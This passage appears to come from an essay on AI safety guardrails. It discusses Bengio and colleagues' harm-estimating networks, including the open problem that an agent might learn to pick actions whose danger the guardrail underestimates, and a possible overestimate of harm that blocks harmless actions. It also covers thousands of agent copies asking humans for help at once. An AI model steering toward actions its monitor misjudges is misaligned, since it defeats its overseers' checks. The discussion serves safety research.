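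Ensembles are the usual substitute, but the proofs do not apply to them because there is no guarantee that any of the few trained networks is correct. Bengio and colleagues hope to train one network to estimate the weights and another to search for plausible theories that predict harm. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, because an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the networks underestimate. They also have no limit on how much the guardrail might overestimate harm. A theory that predicts harm from a harmless action can remain plausible however much data is collected if nobody ever tries the action.

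### When every copy stops at once

The theorems about asking for help consider a single agent and assume that a human is always available to answer. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent and the same unfamiliar event gives each a 30% chance of asking, about 3,000 questions arrive together. Christiano raised this as an open problem, asking whether waiting is safe if all the well-behaved systems might block at the same moment. Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would research how to organise the world, rather than with trillions of robots under human oversight. That avoids the problem at first, but it doesn't help a designer who already has thousands of agents in use.

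Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking the human can never make a safe situation unsafe, and she added that people should question this assumption. It fails, for example, for a car in a fast lane.
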